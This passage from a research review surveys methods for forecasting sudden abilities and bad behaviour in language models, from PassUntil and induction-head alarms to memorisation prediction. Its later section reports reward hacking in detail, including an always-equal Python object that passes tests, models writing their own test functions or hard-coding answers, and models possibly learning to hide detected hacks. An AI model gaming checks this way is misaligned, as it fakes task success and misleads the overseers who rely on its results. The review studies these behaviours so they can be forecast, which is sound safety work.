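Snell and colleagues made one forecast for larger models, using APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. The LLaMA 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters solved at most 0.16% of the problems. After fine-tuning all three, the researchers forecast that a LLaMA 2 model would begin to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a 90% range of roughly 250 to 500 billion. A second method gave a range of 225 to 830 billion. The outcome was unknown when they made the forecast, and it remains untested because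 Meta has not released a LLaMA 2 model of that size. Meta's later model with 405 billion parameters doesn't test the forecast, because it was trained on different data.

### PassUntil: trying until something works

A score of zero on an ordinary test can hide a small chance of success. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) measures this chance with a method called PassUntil. A model keeps attempting a problem until it has succeeded $r$ times, where $r$ is usually 1 or 2. If this takes $K$ attempts, the estimated success rate is $r/K$. The researchers gave up on a problem after 100,000 attempts.

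Suppose a model solves a problem once in 20,000 attempts on average. A test with 100 attempts has only a 0.5% chance of finding even one success. For a 95% chance, the testers need

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-1/20{,}000)}\approx 60{,}000$$

attempts. If the true rate is one in a million, they need about 3 million, and a limit of 100,000 will miss it nine times out of ten. HumanEval has 164 problems, so testing one weak model on all of them could take up to 16 million attempts.

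One success also gives only a rough estimate. If testers stop at the first success, after $K$ attempts, the estimate $1/K$ is too high on average because a lucky early success produces a very high value. At a true rate of 1 in 20,000, the average estimate is about ten times the true rate. If they stop at the second success, $r/K$, where $r$ is the number of successes, averages about twice the true rate, and using $(r-1)/(K-1)$ instead removes the bias. Stopping at the first success overestimates the weakest models' success rates by the largest factor, which could distort the trend a forecaster wants to extend.

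To test the method, Hu and colleagues trained two series of models with between 30 million and 2.4 billion parameters. They expected the success rate $P$ to follow

$$P(N)=e^{-cN^{-\alpha}},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, and $c$ and $\alpha$ are constants. This is close to the formula OpenAI used for GPT-4. They fitted it to models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and forecast the results of the largest one, first for each test as a whole and then problem by problem. For problems that the small models never solved, the second version also used the loss on the correct answer.

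| Test | Actual success rate | Error, whole test | Error, problem by problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, first series | 5.99% | +9% | −0.05% |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.28% | +21% | +3% |
| Date Understanding | 0.35% | +9% | +2% |
| Emoji Movie | 0.26% | −9% | +19% |

(The errors are percentages of the actual rate. In Emoji Movie, the model has to name a film from a row of emoji.)

The 0.05% error given in the paper's abstract is the smallest of the eight, but most of the errors are small for abilities that an ordinary test would barely detect. However, the step from 1.5 to 2.4 billion parameters is short. The researchers increased the training data in proportion to model size, so the largest model used only about 2.6 times as much computing power as the next largest. The largest model was also still bad at all these tasks, so the experiment doesn't show that the formula holds through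 a jump to competence.

Hu and colleagues also tested the formula on eight puzzles in which a model must pick up an unusual pattern from a few examples. On five, the success rate rose increasingly faster than the formula predicted, which they call *accelerated emergence*. On the other three, the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts, so there was too little data to tell whether the formula held.

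They could rule out one popular explanation, that jumps happen because a task has many steps. If success at each step follows the formula, success at the whole task improves more slowly than the formula predicts, since the hardest steps eventually hold it back. They suggest instead that a model may have more than one way of solving a problem. Take an invented case with two methods, whose success rates at relative model size $N$ are

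$$P_1=e^{-8N^{-0.1}},\qquad P_2=e^{-20N^{-0.5}}.$$

At size 1, the first method works 0.03% of the time and the second almost never. At size 10, each works about 0.2% of the time. A forecaster who extended the trend from these two sizes would expect about 0.7% at size 100, but the second method would succeed 13.5% of the time, a jump the forecaster could not have seen in the small models' scores. A curve based on two methods fitted the puzzle results better than the original formula, but Hu and colleagues fitted it only after seeing the results and call their test of the idea superficial.

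Rare successes can also be dangerous in themselves. An attacker who can easily check whether an attempt worked may let the model keep trying. With a success rate of 1 in 20,000, the chance of at least one success in 20,000 attempts is 63%. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) studies how to forecast the chance of success over many attempts from a limited number of samples. It finds that standard curve-fitting methods have statistical flaws that make them less accurate, especially when data are scarce.

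### Easy and hard questions that cancel out

PassUntil doesn't work for multiple-choice tests, where random guessing gets a quarter of four-option questions right on average. Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, looked for hidden changes in performance on such tests by sorting the questions by difficulty. They tested 56 models and scored each answer by $-(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave the right option divided by the total probability it gave all the options. The easy questions were those on which the models below the jump had the highest average score.

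On six tests where the overall score jumped as models grew, scores on hard questions generally followed a U shape, falling and then rising, while scores on easy questions tended to rise, fall and then rise again. Before the jump, these trends roughly cancelled out, so the overall score stayed flat. It rose quickly once scores on both groups were improving.

One hard MMLU question asks which way heat does *not* flow under the second law of thermodynamics. Smaller models gave the right option the lowest probability of the four and favoured an answer that would be right without the "not". A slightly better model may do worse on such a question because it handles the rest of the question better but still misses the negation.

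To make a forecast, Wu and Lo divided the questions into three groups by difficulty, fitted separate curves to the easiest and hardest groups using only models below the jump, and averaged the two curves. They then converted the average into accuracy. On MMLU, this method predicted the rise, while an S-shaped curve fitted directly to accuracy did not. It also predicted the rise on arithmetic and on a set of questions in Persian.

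However, the method relied heavily on hindsight. The researchers located each jump by eye from the larger models' results, which a real forecaster wouldn't have. They also knew that performance on both the hard and easy questions improves after the jump when they chose a parabola for the hard questions and a fifth-degree polynomial for the easy ones. Once a decline begins to slow, a parabola fitted to it must eventually turn upwards, whether or not the models improve. More flexible curves gave poor forecasts.

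Wu and Lo also tried limits on computing power further below the jump, at about 1/1.6 and 1/2.5 of the original limit. Most of the forecasts still showed the rise, but the fifth-degree version failed on MMLU at the 1/1.6 limit.

The sorting may also create part of the pattern. The weakest models spread their probability almost evenly, while somewhat stronger ones make confident guesses. Some questions will then count as easy or hard only because those guesses happened to be right or wrong. The two groups would move apart even if the models had learned nothing. The same sorting produced no such pattern on three tests without a jump, which counts against this explanation, but models were already learning the answers to those tests. Wu and Lo advise against relying on any single method because of possible false alarms and misses.

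### What a forecaster must already have

| Method | What it needs beforehand | Furthest reach tested |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | A test, good training examples, and checkpoints trained on the same data | 4.3 times the computing power |
| PassUntil | A test that is almost impossible to pass by guessing, and an automatic check of each answer | About 2.6 times |
| Sorting by difficulty | Multiple-choice questions with known answers, many models, and a good guess at the shape of the curves | About 2.5 times |

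These requirements are easy to meet for school mathematics but much harder to meet for many dangerous abilities. To forecast by fine-tuning whether a model could help make a biological weapon, someone would have to collect good examples of that help and train a model on them. PassUntil would need a program to judge whether each of up to 100,000 sets of instructions would work. The requirements are easier to meet for finding software flaws, because a computer can often run an attack and check whether it succeeds. Multiple-choice questions are safer to write and mark, but they test knowledge more than the ability to carry out a long task. Snell and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on one task may work less well for agents, which must combine many skills.

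Nobody appears to have published a test of these three methods on models from 2025 or 2026. The emergence law is based on pretraining loss, so it may not carry over to models whose abilities depend more on post-training. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes another approach, which uses simpler tasks whose scores correlate with the later ability. The proxy metrics of Patel and colleagues are another option. When they ranked models, they used three strong AI models as the "experts" who supplied solutions, and kept even the solutions with wrong answers. That makes the method easier to use on a small model, but a company building the most capable model in a field may have no stronger model to supply the solutions.

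All of these methods also depend on somebody having thought of the ability and written a test for it. If nobody had imagined the ability, there would be no examples for fine-tuning, no answers to check and no questions to sort, so a laboratory could apply every method correctly and still get no warning.

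## Induction heads: warning signs inside a single training run

Fine-tuning, PassUntil and sorting by difficulty all rely on a model's answers. Researchers can also look inside a model during training for parts that an ability will later depend on. They have tested this most thoroughly on the simple ability to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. This ability depends on a small mechanism that forms suddenly, but only after another part it needs has formed.

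### How an induction head works

An *induction head* is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that came after it. If a story has mentioned a Mrs Dursley and the latest word is "Mrs", the head makes "Dursley" a more likely prediction for the next word. It works even on random tokens, so it doesn't depend on which words usually go together.

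Two heads in different layers have to work together:

1. A *previous-token head* in an earlier layer adds to each token a record of the token before it. "Dursley" now carries the information that it followed "Mrs".
2. The induction head, in a later layer, searches for a token that followed "Mrs", finds "Dursley" and copies it.

An ordinary model with only one layer can't do this, because the second step needs the output of the first.

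Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 models through training. They measured how much the models gained from more context by comparing the loss on the 500th token of a passage with the loss on the 50th. The difference was below 0.15 until about 2.5 billion tokens of training, then reached about 0.4 by 5 billion and stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as high a probability at the 500th token as at the 50th. Induction heads formed in the same period, which was perhaps 1 to 2% of the way through training for the large models. The change was big enough to show as a bump in the overall loss.

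In small models, the evidence that induction heads cause this improvement is strong. When Olsson and colleagues removed the induction heads from small models built only from attention layers, nearly all the benefit of a longer passage disappeared. When they changed the design so that a single layer could do both steps, one-layer models gained the ability and deeper models gained it earlier in training. For large models, they had only a correlation, sometimes based on just 15 checkpoints.

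The previous-token head forms before the induction head. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) saw this order in a model with about 3 million parameters. Howe found it in public models too. After 1.07 billion tokens, Pythia models scored 0.37 on a measure of previous-token attention, about ten times the starting level, but only 0.019 on a measure of induction. By the next checkpoint, at about 2.1 billion tokens, the induction score had jumped to 0.93. The order was the same in two generations of OLMo models. But in OLMo 2, the checkpoints before and after the jump were 20 billion tokens apart, so we can learn little from them about how much warning the previous-token head gives.

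### Progress that the scores miss

For some abilities, partial progress can't show up in a test score. In a *parity* task, a network receives a string of random zeros and ones and must determine whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd or even. It has to learn which positions count. If three positions count and the network uses only two of them, its answers are no better than chance. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, 2022) found that networks learned this task abruptly after a long flat period. Training had been strengthening the right solution throughout that period without visibly changing the loss or the error rate, so the networks had not found it by luck.

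*Grokking* is a similar delay in which a model memorises its training examples early but succeeds on new ones only much later. The standard example is modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers analysed a trained model and found that it added numbers using trigonometry. They then measured how much of this mechanism was present at earlier checkpoints, and found that it had grown gradually while scores on new examples stayed near chance.

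Such a measurement could give early warning, but in this case the researchers needed the finished model to find out what to measure. According to Barez and colleagues, nearly all the evidence that internal changes come before new behaviour is retrospective in this way. They include evidence from the *local learning coefficient*, which Hoogland and colleagues used. This coefficient reflects how freely a model's parameters can change without affecting its loss. Its plateaus divide training into stages that match known changes in the model, but nobody has yet used it to predict a change.

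### Thirty runs that differ only in seed

Howe scored the previous-token head as a forecast of induction heads. The main experiment used 45 small transformers and an artificial language that often repeated parts of its own sequences. Thirty of the models had identical settings and differed only in seed. The other 15, the *blocked runs*, could not develop induction heads because ten trained on a version of the language without repetition and five had only one layer. The blocked runs made it possible to count false alarms, which is hard with public models because nearly all of them learn to copy.

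The alarm went off when the previous-token score reached 0.10. Howe counted the ability as present once copying lowered the model's loss by 2 at two checks in a row, which makes the right token about 7.4 times as likely. All 30 unblocked models met this criterion between steps 5,650 and 7,400.

The alarm came before the event in every one of these runs, with a median lead of 975 steps, or about 15% of the time from the start of training to the event. The rank correlation between alarm and event was 0.977. (It would be exactly 1 if the runs had their alarms in the same order as their events.)

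An alarm based on the training loss had the same rank correlation to three decimal places, but its median lead was only 50 steps. In at least one run it came 25 steps too late, even though Howe had chosen the best loss threshold with hindsight. The plan had been to compare the two methods by rank correlation alone, which would have made them look equally good. But an alarm can rank the runs perfectly just by detecting each event as it happens, so a fair comparison also needs the lead time.

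Howe then used 15 of the runs to set a forecast range of 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm, and the events in the other 15 runs all fell inside it. But anyone who had seen the earlier runs could have predicted, before a new run with the same settings began, that its event would come between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm narrows that range from 1,750 steps to 300, which is a real improvement but a smaller one than you would expect from a correlation of 0.977.

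The first two blind tests were stricter because Howe published the rule before training the new models and did not change it afterward. In one test, the models were wider and the language had less repetition, and all ten events fell inside the forecast range. In the other, the language was new, and nine of the ten events fell inside the range. Each test included three blocked runs, and none of the six produced a false alarm.

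### A language designed to cause false alarms

There were no false alarms in the main experiment either, although Howe had predicted that previous-token heads would form even in models that never saw repetition. They didn't, because without repetition the models didn't need them to learn the language, which made the blocked runs an easy test.

So Howe designed a "trap" language in which the previous token helps to predict the next one even when nothing repeats. Every model would now benefit from forming a previous-token head. This time, as predicted, the alarm went off in all ten blocked runs, between steps 650 and 4,400.

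The fix was to require both the previous-token score and a slight early improvement in copying at the same check. The copying signal alone gave brief false alarms in two of ten runs. Together, the two signals gave none in the ten blocked runs. In the ten runs that did develop the ability, they put the events in exactly the right order, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. Howe had specified this combination before the test, so it was not chosen to fit the results.

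The same problem could easily arise with dangerous abilities. To find software flaws, a model must first be able to follow what a program does. It will learn that from ordinary programming anyway, so an alarm based on that skill would go off for nearly every modern model.

Across all the experiments, the combined alarm gave no false alarms in 33 blocked runs. The true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 8.7% (at 95% confidence), and at that rate, most alarms for rare jumps would be false. It would take hundreds of blocked runs to show that an alarm for a rare event is trustworthy.

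### Why the event comes at 1.19 times the alarm step

The fixed lead of 975 steps did not last. Halving the learning rate made the gap between alarm and event 2.27 times as long, and halving the *batch size*, the number of sequences the model processes before each update, made it 2.35 times as long. Looking back over 80 runs, Howe noticed that the alarm nevertheless came at about the same fraction of the way to the event. The median was 84.3%, and the range was 73.9 to 89.8%. This gives a new rule:

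$$t_{\text{event}}\approx\frac{t_{\text{alarm}}}{0.843}\approx 1.19\,t_{\text{alarm}},$$

with a forecast range of 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step. An alarm at step 5,000 means that the event should come at about step 5,950, and within 5,550 to 6,800.

Howe tested this rule on new runs with a new learning rate, and all five events fell inside the range. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since it is consistent with a true success rate as low as 55%.

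The new rule is less precise than the old fixed-lead rule. For an alarm at step 5,000, it gives a range 1,250 steps wide, compared with 300 for the old rule. In the main experiment, the events in all 30 runs fell within a span of only 1,750 steps, so the new rule would have added little there. It is more useful when the settings change and there are no earlier runs to compare with.

The rule also limits how early a warning can come. If it held for a dangerous ability that appeared on day 50 of a training run, the warning sign would appear on about day 42. A company that checked its model every two weeks might not see the sign until after the ability had appeared. Nobody knows why the fraction is about 84%, or whether it would be the same for another ability.

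### What failed, and what is missing

Howe's earlier experiments, on 466 grokking runs, had more failures. A forecaster that combined several internal signals worked well under ordinary settings, with a median lead of 10,400 steps, or 60% of the delay before the model generalised. It failed when Howe changed the training method, which disturbed the signals that had kept false alarms low. A simpler signal still worked after the change but was more prone to false alarms. Thresholds set on arithmetic didn't work on image recognition, and vice versa. In one set of arithmetic runs, no method could keep false alarms to 5%, because the blocked runs showed stronger signs of progress than the successful ones.

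Howe wrote down in advance which results would count as failures, and reports that four of these conditions were met over the whole project. This makes the successes more credible. However, no outside party held the predictions or scored the results, whereas the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability does both for earthquake models.

Howe also acknowledges the limits of this work. The language-model experiments cover only one ability, in small models, and its precursor was already known. Researchers don't know of a precursor for most of the abilities that worry safety teams. AI companies also train each of their largest models only once, so they have no blocked runs at that scale to use for counting false alarms.

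Howe suggests that companies could make models that lack a particular ability by removing the training data it needs. This is at least conceivable for biological weapons, since Barez and colleagues report that researchers have already experimented with filtering hazardous biology out of pretraining data. A filtered model would show whether an alarm for that ability goes off even when the model lacks the necessary knowledge. But a single filtered run could reveal only a very high false-alarm rate, and dozens of runs would be too expensive except with small models.

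### Predicting the time before training starts

A company would rather know the timing before it starts a run. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that two settings largely determine when induction heads form: the batch size $B$ and the length of each sequence in tokens, $C$. The number of training tokens at which the heads begin to form is about

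$$N=e^{13.26}\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}.$$

When the batch size doubles, the model needs about 55% more tokens but 23% fewer updates, because each update covers twice as much text. The predicted and actual values had a correlation of 0.986, and repeating six of the combinations with two more seeds gave similar results.

Pythia models use about 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens per update, so the formula gives about 0.8 billion tokens. Howe's measurements suggest this estimate is somewhat early, because the induction score was still near zero at 1.07 billion tokens. The estimate is still close for a formula that uses only two numbers.

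Model size, from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, made no significant difference to when induction heads formed. A company could train a small model with the large model's settings and learn roughly when the large one will form them. This is one of the clearest cases in which a small model can forecast a sudden change in a larger one. Forecasts from the smallest models may be unreliable, however. In the Pythia experiments, which used ten seeds per size, larger models learned to repeat a sequence earlier on average, and some of the smallest never did.

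The formula gives the same time for all 30 of Howe's runs, because they had the same settings. Howe's method can use the previous-token head to predict which runs will be early or late, but only once training is well under way.

The formula also depends on the data. Aoyama and colleagues found that induction heads don't form at all if pairs of tokens repeat too rarely or too unreliably. The effect of sequence length can also reverse. Longer sequences made induction heads form earlier in ordinary text, but Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that the time needed grows with the square of the length in a minimal artificial task. Aoyama and colleagues discuss a similar conflict with another study and suggest that longer passages of real text contain more repetition to learn from, but that a longer sequence also makes the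 right token harder to find.

### Spectral signals

It is hard to know the relevant circuit in advance, so some researchers look for general signs that a model is about to change. One candidate is *spectral* signals, which summarise the eigenvalues of a matrix calculated from the model. These eigenvalues show how the model's activity is spread over different directions. Max Hennick and Guillaume Corlouer proposed signals of this kind in 2026, including one modelled on heat capacity, which in physics can peak when a material changes phase. They examined four kinds of transition, but Howe points out that they gave no lead times or false-alarm rates and didn't compare their signals with simpler methods.

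Howe's own attempt shows why these figures matter. In the grokking experiments, a spectral signal that needed no knowledge of the task seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, far more than any other method, but it gave false alarms on new runs. It had mostly been detecting which runs Howe had altered to change the timing, and those runs did generalise at different times. Hennick and Corlouer's signals might pass the same test, but nobody can say how reliable they are until somebody runs it.

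### Which texts will a model memorise?

Researchers can use memorisation to compare directly how well smaller models and earlier checkpoints forecast what a large model will do. Language models can reproduce parts of their training text word for word, including personal information. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) asked whether a company could find out with little compute which texts a large model will memorise. They counted a text as memorised if the model, given its first 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly.

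"Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models" describes attempts to predict what the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model would memorise, first from smaller Pythia models and then from its own checkpoints. All the models were trained on the same data in the same order. The compute figures in the table are rough estimates based on the number of parameters and training tokens.

| Forecaster | Share of the full run's computing power | Alarms that were right | Memorised texts it caught |
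|---|---|---|---|
| 70-million model | 0.6% | 96% | 20% |
| 1.4-billion model | 12% | 93% | 55% |
| 2.8-billion model | 23% | 91% | 66% |
| 6.9-billion model | 58% | 88% | 80% |
| Checkpoint at 16% of training | 16% | 92% | 50% |
| Checkpoint at 30% of training | 30% | 92% | 58% |
| Checkpoint at 58% of training | 58% | 91% | 71% |
| Checkpoint at 86% of training | 86% | 94% | 92% |

False alarms are rare here, but misses are common. If a small model has memorised a text, the large one almost certainly will too. But the large model also memorises many texts that the small one doesn't, which are the ones that matter for privacy. A false alarm wastes a cheap trial run, while a miss may let an expensive finished model leak somebody's address. Biderman and colleagues concluded that neither kind of forecaster is reliable unless it uses a large share of the full run's computing power.

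For about the same compute, a smaller, fully trained model identified more of the texts a large model would memorise than a partly trained checkpoint of the large model did. This is somewhat surprising, because the checkpoint is an earlier version of the large model itself. The comparison isn't exact, since the researchers tested the checkpoints only on text from the first part of training. An early draft reported much higher figures for the checkpoints because of a programming error. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, still describe checkpoints as the better forecasters, which is hard to reconcile with the corrected figures. They also say that predicting which texts a model will memorise remains an unsolved problem.

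Signals from inside the model may improve forecasts. In *Don't Forget!*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly each text pushed the model's parameters towards reproducing that text, and how strongly the rest of the training pushed against this. They combined these measurements with the loss to predict which of 128 texts a model would eventually memorise. For the billion-parameter Pythia model, the predictions were 90.6% accurate at step 10,000, 7% of the way through training, compared with 84.4% using the loss alone. The internal measurements helped more in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, where they raised accuracy from 77.3% to 88.3%.

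These figures come from a sample in which half the texts were memorised, so guessing would have scored 50%. Memorised texts are much rarer in real training data, so a much larger share of the alarms would be false. Eichin and colleagues also knew from the finished models which texts had been memorised, and used this to fit their method. They describe the test as a proof of concept, and say that measuring a whole training set this way would take too much computing power.

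## Reward hacking and rare harmful answers: forecasting bad behaviour

The forecasts so far have mostly concerned what a model can do, but a safety team also needs to know how it will behave. A model that can cheat on a task may never cheat, or may cheat constantly after a little more training. A model that refuses a dangerous request a thousand times may still answer it once in a million attempts. Researchers have begun trying to forecast both cheating and rare harmful answers.

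### How cheating takes over

Reinforcement learning rewards attempts that score well, and *reward hacking* happens when a model gets a high score without doing the task. Suppose a model must write a program that sorts a list, and the scorer checks whether the output equals the sorted list. In Python, a program can define an object that counts as equal to anything. If the program returns this object, it passes every test without sorting the list.

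Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, followed a model as it learned this trick. At step 20 of training, it still sorted the list without the trick. By step 140, it wrote in its reasoning that the trick didn't solve the problem but would pass the tests.

Reward hacking can spread quickly because each successful hack makes the next one more likely. Suppose a model hacks in 0.1% of its attempts, and each training step raises the odds of hacking by 10%. The hacking rate is about 1% after 24 steps, 9% after 48, 49% after 72 and 90% after 96. The odds grow at a constant pace, but the hacking rate appears to jump when plotted on a graph.

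Real runs show similar changes. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model's accuracy fell sharply late in training while its reward kept rising. *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?* (2026) describes a medical question-answering model that developed a series of bad behaviours after its reward levelled off at about step 50. Its answers became very short at about step 60, it stopped searching for evidence at about step 110, and it began drifting out of English at about step 140. None of this happened with a weaker reward signal.

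### Simulating a run before it starts

AI companies can try to prevent hacking by fixing the scoring program, but they can't always find every loophole. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) cites a report from Anthropic that loopholes had begun to appear faster than the company could filter or fix them. Instead of trying to fix the loopholes, the researchers tried to predict when hacking would take over, so that a company could choose a safer way to train. They defined the *onset* as the first training step at which at least half of the model's attempts are hacks.

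Their models solved programming problems. The instructions said that a function called `run_tests()` would check each solution, but didn't show the function. A model could therefore write its own, much easier version and get full reward for a wrong answer.

Deng and colleagues found that a higher starting rate of hacking often fails to predict an earlier onset. The invented example shows how a faster-growing hack can overtake one that starts out ten times as common. Raising the starting rate from 0.1% to 1% brings the onset forward from about step 72 to step 48. Keeping the starting rate at 0.1% but raising the growth in the odds from 10% to 20% per step brings it forward to step 38.

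How fast hacking grows depends on the training recipe, including the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of attempts per problem. The onset came earlier with more attempts per problem, probably because the model was more likely to find the hack by chance. It also tended to come earlier when easy problems were put first. Deng and colleagues suggest that correct solutions then become rare late in training, when the hard problems come, and so compete less with the hacks. Runs with the same recipe reached the onset at different steps, so chance matters too.

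SimHack is a simple simulation of this process. It doesn't model the billions of numbers inside the language model, only how often the model behaves in a certain way on each problem:

1. Let the starting model attempt every problem many times, and estimate its chances of a correct answer, a hack or some other failure.
2. Draw simulated attempts from these chances, taking the problems in the planned order.
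3. Update the chances on every problem according to which simulated attempts earned a reward.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the end of the run, then simulate the whole run again, 100 times in all.

Leaving out a smoothing term, the update is

$$\Delta_{t+1}=(1+\eta_t A_t)\,\Delta_t+\eta_t b_t.$$

For hacking, $\Delta_t$ is how far training has shifted the log ratio of hacks to other failures on a problem, and $\eta_t$ is the learning rate. $A_t$ strengthens or weakens the shift so far, and $b_t$ adds a new shift, which can come from hacks on other problems. The researchers estimate $A_t$ and $b_t$ from completed training runs.

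Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 600-million-parameter model, all using one recipe. They then used it to predict the onset for a 4-billion-parameter model under eight recipes, and compared the predictions with real runs held out of the fitting. The median onset was off by 11.3% on average. The rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets was 0.85, so the simulator ranked the recipes well by risk.

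For comparison, predicting the onset from five real runs of each target recipe gave an error of 23.5% and a rank correlation of 0.67. The simulator did better because it can repeat a run as often as needed, while the median of five runs depends heavily on luck.

The average error makes both methods look slightly better than they were, because both had an error of exactly zero on the recipe with the lowest learning rate. Presumably, hacking seldom or never took over on that recipe, and the researchers counted such runs as reaching the onset at the last step. Without that recipe, the errors are 12.9% and 26.9%. The simulator was also hardly better than the five real runs at predicting the early end of the range, the step by which a fifth of runs have reached the onset, which a cautious company would care about most.

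The researchers then used SimHack to choose four new problem orders and trained real models with them. In this prospective test, the onset came 96.6% later on average than with four ordinary orders. The ten small runs took about 133 hours of processor time, and a single run of the larger model takes about 49, so the simulator saves processor time once it replaces three large runs.

All these forecasts hold the loophole and the pool of problems fixed. The simulator has separate fitted values for every problem, so it can't make forecasts for a new problem without more training runs. The researchers had to fit it again for a second loophole, in which models hard-coded the answers to the visible examples. The simulator also relies on a detector that recognises hacks. If a company penalises the hacks it detects, the model may learn to hide them, which would make the counts behind the forecast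 wrong.

### Asking a checkpoint about a hack

SimHack predicts the onset of reward hacking before training, whereas Beigi and colleagues looked for a warning sign during training. They trained seven openly available models on programming problems, rewarding them for passing an incomplete set of tests with three known loopholes, and checked the solutions against a complete set that did not affect the reward. In the model they studied most closely (14 billion parameters), the pass rate on the training tests rose to 86%. On the complete tests, it peaked at 49% around step 100, then fell to 12%.

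They suspected that a model must learn three things before it hacks regularly: whether a solution is correct, whether the tests will accept it, and how to exploit the difference. They call this combined ability *PRIME*. To measure it, they showed each checkpoint the same hacked solutions and asked one question about each of the three. Two other AI models marked the answers from 0 to 5. The PRIME score is the share of hacked solutions on which the checkpoint got at least 4 on all three questions.

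The three parts appeared in the expected order, at about steps 27, 47 and 103. Sustained hacking, which the researchers defined as a rate of at least 25% at two checks in a row, began at about step 164. The combined score passed 0.35 about 40 steps earlier, but the researchers chose the 0.35 threshold after seeing the results.

A better test is whether the score adds anything to the current hacking rate. The researchers sorted 200 checkpoints from before the onset by both measures, and recorded how often the model hacked 20 steps later:

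| PRIME score now | Hacking under 5% now | Middle group | Hacking 15 to 30% now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 12% | 25% |
| Medium | 18% | 31% | 48% |
| High | 37% | 56% | 63% |

Checkpoints that rarely hacked but had a high score reached 37%, compared with 25% for those that already hacked often but had a low score. Monitoring only the hacking rate would therefore have identified the wrong checkpoints as the more worrying ones.

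Some of this difference may be due to timing. The score rises during training, so the high-scoring checkpoints are probably later ones, which are closer to the onset anyway. Comparing this forecast with one based on the step number alone would show how much the questions improve it.

Beigi and colleagues also changed the tests at step 180 of training, when the score was about 0.74 and the hacking rate about 40%. When they closed two of the three loopholes, the model moved to the remaining one. Its answers about that loophole improved 12 to 17 steps before the model began using it more.

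When the researchers switched to the complete tests, hacking fell to 3%, but the score stayed at about 0.73. In the original run, sustained hacking had followed within about 20 steps of a score of 0.55, so the same threshold would have given a false alarm here. These runs serve a similar purpose to Howe's blocked runs. They suggest that the score measures the model's ability to hack, and that it predicts hacking only if hacking is still rewarded. That ability remained dangerous, because when the researchers brought the loopholes back after 80 steps on the complete tests, hacking returned to 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

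The researchers also found patterns in the model's internal activity that matched the three parts of PRIME and appeared a few steps before the answers improved. Removing these patterns cut the hacking rate by 26 percentage points and barely affected the model's coding. But, as with grokking, they needed a late checkpoint to know what to look for, in this case from step 200, when hacking was already common. Even the questions require a collection of hacked solutions, so somebody must already know what the hack looks like.

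### What a ROC-AUC of 0.82 means

In *When RLHF Fails*, Abahana (2026) tried to forecast reward hacking without testing for any particular trick. The model was about the size of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Its reward came from a second model trained to imitate human preferences, as is common in chatbot training. Abahana compared answers to 64 prompts at successive checkpoints and counted a change as reward hacking if the reward rose while an independent AI judge's score fell. This happened in 127 of 1,920 cases (6.6%).

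A statistical model then predicted these cases from measurements at the earlier checkpoint, such as the judge's score, the length of the answer and how repetitive it was. It reached a *ROC-AUC* of 0.82. This means that if we picked one case that turned into reward hacking and one that didn't, both at random, there would be an 82% chance that the model gave the first a higher risk score. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect forecaster would score 1.

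ROC-AUC doesn't depend on how common reward hacking is, so it can make a forecaster of rare events look more useful than it is. Abahana's model caught 79% of the hacks, but because hacks were rare, only 17% of its alarms were correct. A second forecaster had almost the same ROC-AUC (0.81) but caught only about a tenth of the hacks at the threshold used.

The forecaster may also do worse on new prompts or training runs than this result suggests, because Abahana split the cases at random. The forecaster could therefore learn from one case and be scored on another from the same prompt and run. Abahana recommends using the alarms to choose which answers and checkpoints to examine more closely, which seems appropriate given that five out of six alarms are wrong. Barez and colleagues describe a fuller system that would monitor a run, intervene when a measurement left a preset range, and check that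 the fix had worked. They know of no published system that does all of this at scale.

### The worst query in a hundred thousand

A model stays the same after training, but a huge number of people may use it. A safety test might contain a thousand harmful requests, while a popular chatbot handles billions of queries a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used small tests to estimate what would happen over far more queries.

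As in PassUntil, Jones and colleagues looked for chances of success too small for an ordinary test to detect. They measured the chance, $p$, that each query would get a harmful answer.

The biggest risk often comes from the few queries with the highest chances, and *extreme-value theory* is the branch of statistics that deals with such cases. One of its main results is that the largest of many independent values tends, under fairly general conditions, to follow one of only three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assumed that their data followed the type called *Gumbel*, after converting each chance into a score:

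$$\psi=-\ln(-\ln p).$$

For a Gumbel distribution, every fixed step up in the score makes queries rarer by the same factor, much as each step in magnitude does for earthquakes in the Gutenberg-Richter relation. The score of the worst query in $n$ therefore rises in a straight line with $\ln n$. Converting back to probabilities gives

$$-\ln p_{\text{worst}}(n)=A\,n^{-k},$$

where $A$ and $k$ are constants. This has the same form as OpenAI's formula for GPT-4's pass rates, with the number of queries in place of computing power. The power law applies to the negative logarithm of the chance, and not to the chance itself.

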